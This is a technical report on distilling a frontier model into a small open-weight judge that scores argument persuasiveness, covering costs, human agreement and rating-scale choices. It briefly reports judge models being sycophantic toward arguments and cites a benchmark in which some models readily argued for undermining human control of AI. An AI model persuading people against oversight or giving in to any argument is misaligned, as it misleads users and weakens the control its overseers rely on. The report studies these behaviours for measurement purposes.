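# Training a small open-weight judge to score persuasiveness, and checking its agreement

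## What a persuasiveness judge does and why it gets replaced

A persuasiveness judge is a language model that rates how persuasive a text is. Researchers use one when they have more texts than people could rate, for instance to find out which of several AI models argues best. Most start with a frontier judge, a large and usually closed model that they access over the internet and pay for by use. Some then replace it with a small judge, which they make by training an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further) to give the ratings.

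In a single scoring call, the judge receives a claim, such as "The council should close Mill Lane to cars at school drop-off," and an argument for it: "Every morning we gamble with our children's lives. Every single morning! How many small shoes must lie in the road before the council wakes up? Close Mill Lane. Close it now." After the argument comes an instruction to rate how persuasive a typical reader would find it for the claim, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and to reply with one digit. Here the judge replies with the character 3, and a line of code converts it to a number and stores it with the argument.

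### Four things called persuasiveness

"Persuasive" in that instruction could mean at least four things, and researchers have measured all of them under the one word.

One thing a judge can assess is whether a text attempts to persuade at all, which is a yes-or-no question. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) defines an attempt as any content that apparently aims to shape, reinforce or change what someone believes or intends to do, even if it fails. This measure suits safety questions because a model's willingness to argue for joining a terrorist group matters even when the argument is poor.

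Another is persuasive style. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) define this as writing that uses rhetorical devices to influence the reader, whether or not it succeeds. They distinguish it from convincingness, which rests on evidence and logic. For each pair of short texts, three raters picked the one with more persuasive language and marked the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy.

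The Mill Lane call is a request for judged strength, the rater's opinion of how good the argument is. The argument doesn't have to change the rater's mind, so someone who already agrees with the claim, or never will, can still grade it.

Belief change is the difference between a person's stated agreement with a claim before and after reading a text or having a conversation. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic measured it by asking people to rate their support for a claim from 1 to 7, showing them an argument of about 250 words, and asking again. Each argument's score was the average shift among its three readers. Most readers kept the same rating or raised it by one point, so these scores are coarse. Anthropic also tried using models in place of the human readers, but the models' scores correlated poorly with people's.

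The four can differ for the same text. The table gives invented results for the Mill Lane argument and, for contrast, a plain sentence from a traffic report: "Injuries on Alder Road fell from nine a year to two after the council closed it at drop-off time."

| Property | Mill Lane argument | Traffic report |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt to persuade | yes | no |
| Persuasive style, 0 to 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Judged strength, 0 to 9 | 3 | 6 |
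| Average belief change, in points on a 1–7 scale | +0.1 | +0.6 |

The Mill Lane argument is all rhetoric. Readers notice that it contains no evidence, and hardly anyone changes their view. The sentence from the report changes more people's views, even though it doesn't argue for anything.

Tests of persuasion disagree in practice. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published automated tests on the same fifteen models. In one test the model rewrote a text to make it more persuasive, and in another it played a con artist asking for donations. They compared the resulting rankings by Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and near 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.25 across the eight tests that gave stable results, and seven different models ranked first on at least one of the nine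 tests.

The tests' disagreement seems to depend more on the task than on what they scored, above all on whether the task called for honest argument or manipulation. Dementaviciute and her co-authors call this pattern only indicative because there were so few tests. Agreement averaged 0.13 among tests that scored the same kind of thing (belief change, the argument itself, or behaviour) and 0.30 among tests that scored different things, so the results do not support blaming the disagreement on the different meanings of persuasiveness. A researcher should therefore choose both the property to score and the kind of text before training anything, because the small judge will learn whatever its training scores measure.

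### The running example

This report uses an invented project as its example from here on. Ten writer models have each written 10,000 arguments about public policy, 100,000 in all. A researcher wants to score the judged strength of every argument from 0 to 9, mainly to compare the ten writers. A frontier judge has scored 3,000 of the arguments for training, and people have rated a separate random sample of 400.

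### How a small model learns to give the rating

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a short piece of text. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that a token in English is about four characters or three quarters of a word. A single digit is usually one token. After the Mill Lane prompt, a model might give the token "3" a probability of 0.50, "4" 0.30 and "2" 0.15, with the remaining 0.05 spread over all other tokens. The software then picks one token, often at random according to these probabilities, so two identical calls can return different digits. Researchers therefore often call a judge several times on the same text and average the scores.

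The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers set during training. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of one task. Here, each example is a prompt paired with the digit the model should return, and each training step adjusts the parameters slightly to make that digit more probable.

Changing every parameter in a model takes a lot of memory. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) takes less because it trains far fewer numbers. Much of a model consists of large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. The researcher chooses the 16, which is called the rank. The result is a small file that works only with the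 original model.

In distillation, the small judge learns from a larger model's scores, in this case the frontier judge's 3,000 scores. In self-training, the small model labels texts itself, a filter removes doubtful labels (for example, those for texts on which its repeated answers differ), and the model continues training on the rest. Both methods need held-out data, which are texts not used in training, because a model can do well on examples it has trained on and badly on new ones. The 400 arguments with human ratings are the held-out data here.

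### What replacement costs

Judging 100,000 arguments, with five calls per argument and 800 tokens per call, takes 100,000 × 5 × 800 = 400 million tokens. Providers charge different rates for input and output tokens, so suppose each call uses 790 input tokens and 10 output tokens.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest current models, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the input costs $3,160 and the output $200, or $3,360 in total. Anthropic takes 50% off requests that can wait for batch processing, which would bring the total to $1,680 if the discount covers Fable 5.2 as it does the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5, at half the price per token, would also halve the bill. But if the judge writes 300 tokens of reasoning before each digit, the output grows by 150 million tokens, which adds $6,000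 at Fable 5.2's prices.

Qwen3.5 9B, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters, could serve as the small judge. *Available models*, the catalogue of the cloud provider Together AI, lists it at $0.17 per million input tokens and $0.25 per million output tokens, so the same 400 million tokens cost $68. That price is for the model as released. To run a fine-tuned copy, the researcher can rent a whole H100 graphics processor for $5.49 an hour, according to Together AI's *Pricing*. Assuming it handles 10,000 tokens a second, the job takes about 11 hours and costs $61.

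The fixed costs include fine-tuning, which Together AI bills by the token, with a minimum of $4 for most jobs. Three passes over 3,000 examples of 800 tokens each make 7.2 million tokens. Morph's *Together AI Pricing* (2026) gives a July 2026 rate of $0.48 per million tokens for LoRA training of models this size, which would put a run below the minimum. But some model families, including Qwen, have separate rates that start at $3 per million, and at $3 a run costs about $22. The table allows for ten runs because the first is rarely the one to keep.

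The remaining entries are assumptions: three human raters for each of the 400 arguments at $0.50 a rating, and forty hours of a researcher's time at $50 an hour. The frontier judge also has to score those 400 arguments so that the researcher can compare its scores with the human ratings.

| Cost | Frontier judge scores everything | Small judge scores everything |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring 100,000 arguments | $3,360 | $61 |
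| Frontier scores for 3,400 arguments | – | $114 |
| Ten training runs | – | $216 |
| Human ratings of 400 arguments | $600 | $600 |
| Forty hours of extra work | – | $2,000 |
| Total | $3,960 | $2,991 |

Both columns include the human ratings because a frontier judge also needs checking against people. On these figures, the small judge becomes cheaper at about 71,000 arguments. With the batch discount on every frontier call, the threshold rises to about 140,000, and the example project would lose money by switching. For someone with 10,000 arguments to score once, the frontier judge is cheaper, at $336. The case for replacement is much stronger when the frontier judge has to reason at length, or when more texts of the same kind keep arriving, since the small judge scores each further 100,000 for $61.

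### Reasons other than money

Providers limit how many requests a customer can make. Anthropic's limits rise by customer tier, and at a hypothetical 50 calls a minute, the project's 500,000 calls would take about a week. Together AI sets no hard limit on reserved hardware, so the speed depends only on the machine's capacity.

Retirement of model versions is a more serious problem for research, because it stops anyone from repeating a measurement. In their comparison of nine tests, Dementaviciute and colleagues used one dated version of GPT-4o as the judge and one of GPT-4.1 mini as the simulated reader, so that every model met the same conditions. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it will shut both down on January 14, 2027, giving three months' notice although its stated minimum for generally available models is six. The original version of one of the nine tests used an April 2024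 version of GPT-4 Turbo as its judge, which was already due to shut down on October 23, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

A successor may not give the same results as the judge it replaces. Dementaviciute and her co-authors tried a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, on three of their tests. On two of them the ranking of the models hardly changed (correlations of 0.97 or more), but on the third the old and new rankings correlated at only 0.73. A small judge stored on the researcher's own disk stays the same for as long as somebody keeps the files.

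Some texts are too private to send to an outside provider. Anthropic keeps data sent to its Fable models for 30 days by default, with exceptions for eligible customers, and a project with private messages or patient interviews may not have permission for that. RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a Stanford guide, recommends training in the cloud and then copying the adapter to a local cluster for private scoring at scale. This protects the texts in the bulk run, but the training examples still go to the cloud service and, in distillation, to the frontier provider as well. If those are private too, the researcher has to train locally and find another source of training scores.

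The last reason to replace a closed model is that it may refuse to judge harmful persuasion. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of one manipulation test in the nine-test comparison, but it was asked to manipulate, not to grade someone else's text. Kowal and colleagues did get verdicts from an evaluator model on messages that argued for violence. A less visible problem is that a different model may do some of the scoring. Anthropic routes many Fable 5.2 queries on biology and cybersecurity to less capable models when its safeguards flag them, so an argument about pathogen research could be scored by a different model from the rest. Open-weight models can refuse too, as GPT-OSS-120B did in nearly every episode of the con-artist test. Whichever judge a researcher uses, it is worth first counting its refusals on a few hundred of the worst texts.

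### The chain of substitution

The goal in the example is to measure what people think of an argument. The frontier judge stands in for people, and the small judge stands in for the frontier judge. Either substitution can fail even if the other works. For example, a small judge can reproduce a frontier judge almost perfectly, including its mistakes.

Good results on both links do not settle the matter. Suppose the frontier judge's scores correlate at 0.7 with human ratings, and the small judge's scores at 0.9 with the frontier judge's. It is tempting to multiply the two and expect a correlation of 0.63 between the small judge and people. But two correlations a and b only confine the third to the range

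ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)),

which here runs from 0.32 to 0.94. The true value lies near the bottom if the small judge's departures from the frontier judge go against people's opinions, and near the top if they happen to correct the frontier judge's errors. Nothing in the two known correlations can tell a researcher which of these has happened. The 400 human ratings can, provided the researcher compares them with the small judge's scores directly as well as with the frontier judge's.

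## How well frontier judges agree with people about persuasion

The small judge will copy the frontier judge's mistakes, so the frontier judge needs testing first. In published comparisons with people, frontier judges range from barely better than guessing to about as good as a human rater. Much of this variation seems to depend on whether the judge rated how good a text was or predicted whether it changed someone's mind.

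### Anthropic's early attempt

Anthropic's 2024 before-and-after study had 3,832 participants and covered 56 claims on 28 topics, such as content moderation and the ethics of space exploration. Anthropic chose topics on which few people have fixed opinions. As a control, some participants read arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water. Their ratings hardly moved on average, so asking the same question twice did not by itself produce the shifts on the 56 claims.

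Anthropic suggested three possible reasons why its models' scores correlated poorly with people's. Models may favour arguments they wrote themselves, they may be sycophantic, in the sense of giving in to whatever argument they read, or they may lack the practical understanding of people that the task requires. Anthropic gave no figure for the correlation, and the models of early 2024 are long out of date.

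Later work on the same data fits the second reason. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) asked two models to predict a reader's second rating from a claim, an argument and the reader's first rating. The models kept predicting a rise, however weak the argument, until the prompt included a sentence saying that the rating could also fall. With that sentence added, OpenAI's o3 explained 72% of the variation in the second ratings. This is less impressive than it sounds, because o3 was given the first rating and most readers stayed close to it. Google's smaller Gemma-3-12B did no better than guessing the average every time.

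### Rating debate speeches

Judges have done better at rating how good a speech is. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models with people on 631 debate speeches of about 600 words. Fifteen experienced annotators rated each speech from 1 to 5 as an opening speech for its side. Expert debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and the rest came from older automatic systems, one of which used GPT-2.

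In their first test, Sternlicht and colleagues replaced one annotator with a model and measured its agreement with another annotator. Some models agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed among themselves, and Qwen2.5-72B did better. In the second test, they compared each model's ranking of all the speeches with the ranking by average human score. Larger models generally did better on both tests, and those below seven billion parameters did poorly, but o3 did worse than expected for such a strong model. The two tests sometimes ranked models in opposite orders. Llama-3.1-8B beat the 70-billion-parameter version on the first test, apparently because it used the scale more as people do, but did worse on the second.

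The strong judges also scored more harshly than people did, by an amount that depended on the writer. Qwen2.5-72B gave the human debaters about 4 on average, as people did, but it gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. A researcher could correct a uniform markdown by adding it back, but an uneven one is a bigger problem for the example project. The judge could rank the ten writer models correctly and still greatly exaggerate the gaps between them.

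Sternlicht and colleagues had the five best judges score 152 new speeches by GPT-4.1, and all five rated these above the expert debaters' speeches. No people rated the new speeches, so nobody knows whether the judges were right. This is another reason for caution, because the arguments in a present-day project resemble GPT-4.1's writing far more than GPT-2's.

### Predicting whether someone changes their mind

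ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. When a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models took the role of the poster and judged each reply separately on whether it had changed the poster's view.

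The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted three quarters of the replies that had failed to persuade the poster. When Chen and colleagues told it to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, it rejected three quarters of the replies that had succeeded. Its overall error rate hardly changed (46% and 47%). All eight models accepted fewer replies under the observer prompt.

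Chen and colleagues also looked at which features of a reply were associated with success, first for people and then for the eight models together. In the table, a number above 1 means the feature made success more likely, and "n.s." means the effect was not statistically significant.

| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other sites | 1.16 | 1.11 |
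| Content that differs from the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Words of certainty, such as "nothing" | 1.07 | 1.01 (n.s.) |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (n.s.) | 0.90 |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 (n.s.) | 1.05 |

People and models differ most clearly in the third row, where people responded to new material and the models preferred replies that stayed close to the post. The last row shows almost no difference, although Chen and colleagues list formatting as something models favour. The effect of formatting was slightly larger for people than for models, and just missed significance.

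Purely emotional replies changed the poster's mind 42% of the time but persuaded the models only 24% of the time. These made up 1% of the replies, or about 60, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the gap is real, a judge would mark the Mill Lane argument down further than readers would. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility, such as expertise or personal experience.

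The models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people. A researcher therefore can't validate one frontier judge by checking it against another, since both may have the same biases.

These results probably understate the judges' ability. A delta records one person's reaction, and the models knew nothing about that person beyond the post. Some replies without a delta may have persuaded the poster later in the discussion. Nobody could score 100%, and it is unclear what a good score would be. Labruna and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did about as well as people at spotting winning arguments.

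Labruna and colleagues tried what looks like an easier version, where the judge only had to pick the winner in each of 807 pairs. Five models scored each reply from 1 to 10, and the higher score counted as the prediction. Models that saw both replies at once tended to pick the second, regardless of its content. From the replies alone, the models were right 54% to 57% of the time. Showing them the original post raised this to between 59% and 62%. The researchers then had the models score each reply on six persuasion strategies, such as attacking someone's reputation or oversimplifying, and trained a small classifier on those scores, using 2,746 pairs with known outcomes. The best result was 64.5%.

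*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure on the same forum, an AUC of 96.0 for DeepSeek-v3.2, which scored ChangeMyView conversations from 1 to 9 for their effect on the poster. AUC is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen successful case scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 50. But the judge was prompted to base this score on the poster's own replies, so it was recognising when posters said they had changed their minds. That is useful for scoring whole conversations but irrelevant to scoring an argument that nobody has answered yet.

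The same judge's scores for argument quality reached 76.6, and its scores for how well the arguments suited the poster reached 75.0. The judge was instructed not to rely mainly on the outcome but could still see it, so both figures may be too high. Han and colleagues' third check was the closest to real prediction. They removed the poster's last reply and had a model write a substitute from a profile of the poster. The judge's scores for these altered conversations reached only 66.9, or 60.5 without the profile.

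### When people disagree with each other

People often disagree about which of two arguments is more persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) asked 288 people to pick the better argument in pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each person judged ten pairs from a pool of 50, so each pair received about 58 judgments. Two people who saw the same pair agreed only 56.0% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.118. The model used as a judge, GPT-5-mini, picked the argument most people preferred in 72.0% of the pairs.

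Whether 72% is good depends on how often one person sides with the majority. If a share p of people prefer the more popular argument, two people agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

This equals 0.56 when p is about 0.67. So if all the pairs were equally divisive, a single person would side with the majority 67% of the time, and somewhat less often if they were not. The judge, at 72%, seems to have picked the popular choice slightly more often than a typical person would. But that 72% is 36 of 50 pairs, with a 95% interval of about 58% to 83%, and the study covers only one topic and one judge.

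Low agreement among people limits how well any judge can match them, and the limit depends on how many people rate each text. If r is the reliability of one person's ratings (the share of their variation that is not noise), the average of k people has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

A perfect judge would correlate with that average at the square root of this number. If we use alpha as a rough estimate of reliability and set r to 0.118, the highest possible correlation is 0.54 with three raters and 0.82 with fifteen. Anthropic had three readers per argument, so the poor correlation it reported may reflect noisy human scores as well as bad model scores, and we can't tell from the published result how much each contributed.

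A judge's biases matter even though people also disagree with each other, because averaging over thousands of arguments mostly cancels out people's disagreements but not the judge's biases. If the judge adds half a point for bullet points, a writer model that always uses them gains half a point, however many arguments the researcher scores.

Even a few people who often disagree can reveal such a preference. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates compared 180 pairs of legal arguments written by different models and agreed on only 100. Both still rated GPT-5.1 the best writer, as the judge models did, though its lead was statistically significant for only one graduate. The judge models consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did.

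### Nine automated tests on the same models

Dementaviciute and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 between the rankings from different automated tests, with a wide interval of 0.00 to 0.50. Correcting for noise in the scores raises the average only to 0.29. The agreement comes mainly from the weaker models. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran locally and 0.00 among the five frontier models.

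Refusals explain part of the disagreement. In the main analysis, a model that refused to persuade scored zero for that attempt. Leaving these attempts out raises the average correlation to 0.34, but it doesn't remove indirect refusals. In a test that called for arguments in support of false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but it corrected the claim instead in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the false claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. Counting only paragraphs that argued for the false claim raised this test's average correlation with the other tests from −0.26 to 0.38. The researcher in the example project should also record refusals separately, so that they aren't mistaken for weak persuasion.

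General capability may also explain part of the agreement between persuasion tests. Dementaviciute and colleagues measured capability with one test of knowledge and reasoning and another of following instructions. Its correlation with the persuasion rankings ranged from 0.90, for a test about opinions on social issues, to −0.57, for the test with false claims. Removing the part of each ranking that capability predicts lowers the average agreement between tests from 0.25 to 0.15.

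Tests of honest argument, which is what the ten writers in the example produce, agreed with each other more than tests of manipulation did. The five honest-argument tests correlated with each other at 0.56 on average. The three manipulation tests that gave stable results correlated at 0.03 with each other and 0.06 with the rest.

Dementaviciute and colleagues could check their judge against people on only one of the nine tests. In that test, a model explains why one of two arguments is better, and the judge compares the model's explanation with one by GPT-4. On 211 human verdicts, GPT-4o agreed with people 77% of the time, for a kappa of 0.62 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.70). GPT-4 Turbo, the judge from the original study, had a kappa of 0.46. This is strong evidence that GPT-4o can compare short explanations, but it doesn't validate the other eight tests.

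### Copy the judge, change the prompt or train on human ratings

Frontier judges have done little better than guessing when tested on real changes of mind, with GPT-5.5 reaching only 59%, but people also do badly on this test. When rating how strong an argument is, some models have matched the crowd about as well as an individual does, which may be enough for ranking writers. However, judges share preferences that people lack, and hardly anyone has checked them against people on text by recent models.

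Both are right, but about different properties, since judges match people better on the quality of arguments than on belief change. Labruna and colleagues' models also compared replies and still struggled to find the winner, so the comparison format doesn't explain the better agreement. Some of the gap must be noise, because the speech and plastics studies combined many people's opinions, while each delta depends on one person. A frontier judge is a reasonable candidate for scoring judged strength, as in the example, but a poor one for predicting belief change.

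The researcher can then use the 400 human ratings to check how well the frontier judge agrees with people in this project. For each argument, the researcher excludes one of the three raters and averages the other two. If the judge correlates with that average at least as well as the excluded rater does, it is about as good as one more human rater. This test is easy to pass when the raters barely agree with each other, so the judge should also outperform a trivial predictor such as the argument's length. The researcher also compares the judge's average score for each writer with the human average.

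- **Copy the judge** if it passes both tests and does not favour some writers over others. It doesn't matter much if all its scores are too low by the same amount. With about 40 rated arguments per writer, and differences between judge and people that typically vary by two points, only a bias of more than about 0.6 points will show up clearly.
- **Change the prompt** if the judge fails or favours some writers. The studies suggest a few things to try: giving it the context of the argument, having it predict a reader's reaction instead of playing the reader, reminding it that an argument can backfire, or asking for reasons before the score. The last of these helped most of the larger models slightly in the debate study and hurt some smaller ones. The researcher should choose between prompts on new ratings, because the winner on the 400 will look better than it is. Another 100 arguments with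 three ratings each cost $150.
- **Train on human ratings** if no prompt passes, or if the goal is to predict belief change, which takes before-and-after ratings. Three ratings for each of 3,000 training arguments would cost $4,500, which is more than the frontier judge charges for scoring all 100,000.

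## Choosing a scale and reading a number from the reply

Before a judge scores anything, the researcher has to decide which numbers it may return and how a program will read the number from its reply. A bad choice in either case can move a writer model's average score by a point or more. Both choices are also hard to change once the small judge has learned them.

### How many levels a judge can tell apart

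A finer scale helps only if the judge can use it. Kowal and colleagues tested this in the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), their benchmark of whether models will argue for harmful claims. A writer model talks to a second model that plays a skeptical user, and a third model, the evaluator, assesses each of the writer's messages. They drew a level at random from a scale of 2, 3 or 100 levels, told the writer to persuade that hard, and had the evaluator rate the message on the same scale. The table gives the evaluator's accuracy at recovering the requested level.

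| Levels | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The columns appear to name the writers, as in the benchmark's other checks, so the lower figures for Llama may only mean that Llama followed the instruction less closely. On the 100-level scale, the evaluator favoured certain values, such as 85, whatever level the writer had been given. Kowal and colleagues therefore kept only the two-level version, which asks whether a message attempts to persuade. Inspect Evals' *APE*, a reimplementation in a collection of AI tests hosted by the UK government, also offers only this version.

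The test is weaker evidence against fine scales than it looks. If a rating has to match the requested level exactly, 84 for a requested 85 is as wrong as 10. More importantly, nobody checked that the messages actually differed in line with the levels requested of the writer. A model may write much the same thing at 40 as at 60, especially since the graded instructions still ended by telling it to persuade "as if your life depends on it". Readers might have found many gradations of persuasiveness in the messages that didn't match the requested levels.

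Kowal and colleagues checked the two-level version against human labels. Three researchers labelled a sample with roughly equal numbers of attempts and non-attempts, leaving out flat refusals as too easy. The evaluator matched the majority label 84% of the time, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. The researchers' agreement with one another was 0.57 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters. On harmful topics the evaluator matched the majority only 77% of the time, although the researchers agreed with one another most there (0.76), so those misses look like the evaluator's mistakes. On topics of plain fact, the researchers hardly agreed with one another (0.15).

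A two-level scale can still separate models well if a researcher averages over many texts. When Inspect Evals ran three models in March 2026, GPT-4.1 attempted persuasion on 98% of the topics about undermining human control of AI, Claude Sonnet 4 on 93% and o4-mini on 20%, roughly as in the original study. Averaging also works for human ratings. In *A Multi-persona Framework for Argument Quality Assessment*, Jin, Bao and colleagues (2025) used a collection of 30,000 arguments in which ten people per argument had answered only whether they would recommend it. A weighted average of those answers gives each argument a score between 0 and 1. But this project needs a score for each argument, and a single yes from one judge gives little information about it.

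### 0 to 5, 0 to 10 or 0 to 100

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on three scales. The items came from six benchmarks, on topics such as toxicity, summaries and chatbot answers. For each scale, they compared the average human score with the average model score using the intraclass correlation (ICC). The ICC is 1 when the two sets of scores are identical, and it falls if one set is consistently higher, even when the rankings match.

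| Scale | ICC between people and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.111 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.122 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.115 |

The differences are small and don't hold for every task. On chatbot answers, the 0–10 scale did best (0.570, against 0.517 for 0–5), though each benchmark contributed only 25 items. Li and colleagues also allowed fractions on all three scales, so their study compares ranges of numbers and provides little evidence about how many levels a judge needs.

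Their results by task matter more for persuasion, because judging persuasiveness is presumably closer to judging chatbot answers or summaries than to judging whether two sentences mean the same. On the 0–5 scale, the panel of six models had a reliability of 0.97 for sentence similarity, but only 0.63 for chatbot answers and 0.57 for summaries, where the human panel reached 0.90 and 0.93. Scores from the same model on different scales also agreed less on these two tasks.

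Converting scores from one scale to another by arithmetic is unsafe for the same reason. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) changed only the numbers a judge could use and rescaled the results to a common range. Moving from a five-point scale to 0–100 shifted the rescaled score by more than 10 points out of 100 in 5% of cases on one mathematics benchmark and in 24% on a test of following instructions. An unusual range, −2.35 to 7.85, raised the instruction-following figure to 29%.

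Some judges use only a few of the scores on their scale. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 15 Thai bar exam essays in half-point steps and gave each one either 3.5 or 7.5. Counting the scores would have revealed the problem, but reading the written justifications would not have, because they were coherent legal analyses.

The example project keeps the 0 to 9 scale, even though it is close to the range that did worst for Li and colleagues. Each score is a single character, which makes the judge's probabilities much easier to read, and calibration can remove any part of the lower ICC that comes from a constant offset. Before paying for 3,000 frontier scores, the researcher should score about 200 arguments and count how often each digit occurs. If two digits cover nearly everything, describing each level in the prompt may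 spread the scores out. If the scores still cluster, the researcher can use a shorter scale without losing anything.

### Scores or pairs

A researcher can show the judge two arguments and ask which is more persuasive, instead of asking for a score. Kowal and colleagues note that Pauli and her co-authors had some success with pairs of texts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) examines whether the answer with the higher score also wins when the judge sees both answers together. It attributes the mismatches to poor calibration of the judge's internal scale, which matters less when the judge has a second text for comparison.

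Pairs have problems of their own. Judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as earlier work cited by Li and colleagues found. They also favour a position, as Labruna's models did when they kept picking the second reply. The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders. Suppose the judge picks argument A with probability 0.40 when A comes first and 0.80 when it comes second. If position adds or subtracts a fixed amount on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), averaging the two log-odds cancels it:

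½ [ln(0.40/0.60) + ln(0.80/0.20)] = ½ (−0.41 + 1.39) = 0.49,

which corresponds to a probability of 0.62 that A is the stronger argument. If the judge returns only a choice, and picks whichever text comes second both times, the pair counts as a tie.

The project scores arguments individually because comparing them in pairs would leave most of the 100,000 arguments without a score. A win rate also depends on the opponents, so adding an eleventh writer would require new comparisons with the other ten. If the only goal were to rank the writers, pairs would work and take fewer calls. Ten writers form 45 pairings, and comparing 1,000 pairs of arguments for each, in both orders, takes 90,000 calls, compared with 500,000 in the scoring plan. A few hundred pairs are still useful for checking whether the argument with the higher score usually wins.

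### Ways to ask for the number

The simplest prompt asks for a rating without specifying a format, so a program has to search free text for the number. It is safer to ask the judge to end with a line containing "Score:" and one digit. Kowal and colleagues used a variant in which the evaluator wrote a short explanation, a vertical bar and then the number alone.

A third option is JSON, a standard text format with named fields, such as {"score": 7}. A schema lists the fields and the values each may take. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably included the requested JSON, but only a few consistently returned it without other text. The parser, the code that extracts the score, therefore has to find the JSON inside a longer reply.

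Field order also matters, because a score written before the explanation can't draw on it. One prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) requires the verdict before the explanation. Whether reasoning should come first is unsettled. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that removing the reasoning made most judges less consistent on easy comparisons, but on hard ones a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly. Jin and colleagues found that their fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter model did better with the score first.

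Valid JSON can contain a wrong number, so a provider's schema option doesn't replace checking the reply. All 21 models in *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, yet none got more than 80.4% of the values right. When the provider also enforced the schema, value accuracy barely changed, and GPT-5.4's rate of valid JSON fell from 87% to 81%.

### Restricting the judge to valid tokens

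In constrained decoding, software blocks every token that would break the required format. If the judge may return only a digit, the probability of digit d becomes

P′(d) = P(d) / Z,

where Z is the total probability the judge gave to all the allowed tokens. In the Mill Lane example, Z is 0.95 if the judge gave no probability to digits other than 3, 4 and 2, and their probabilities rise from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15 to 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. Every digit grows by the same factor, so the restriction can't change which digit is the most likely.

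Many researchers nevertheless believe that restriction harms answers, largely because Tam and colleagues found in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) that models reasoned worse inside a JSON schema than in free text. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, testing ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing tasks. For the six open-weight models, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcement lowered it by a further 1.6. Qwen3-8B lost 6.6 points without enforcement and 8.7 with it. Three newer closed models lost almost no accuracy from the request. Letting a model answer freely first and reformat the answer in a second step recovered most of the loss.

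Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proved in *Constrained Decoding* that restricting the final answer cannot make the correct answer less likely, provided the prompt and reasoning are held fixed and the restriction permits the correct answer. In their experiments on models of up to 32 billion parameters, restricted decoding matched or beat unrestricted decoding under the same prompt. It raised the score of Qwen3.5 9B, the candidate for the small judge, from 86.8% to 89.9% on a letter puzzle. The two studies are mostly consistent, because the proof covers only the final answer, while Lee and colleagues also enforced the format while the model was still working out its answer.

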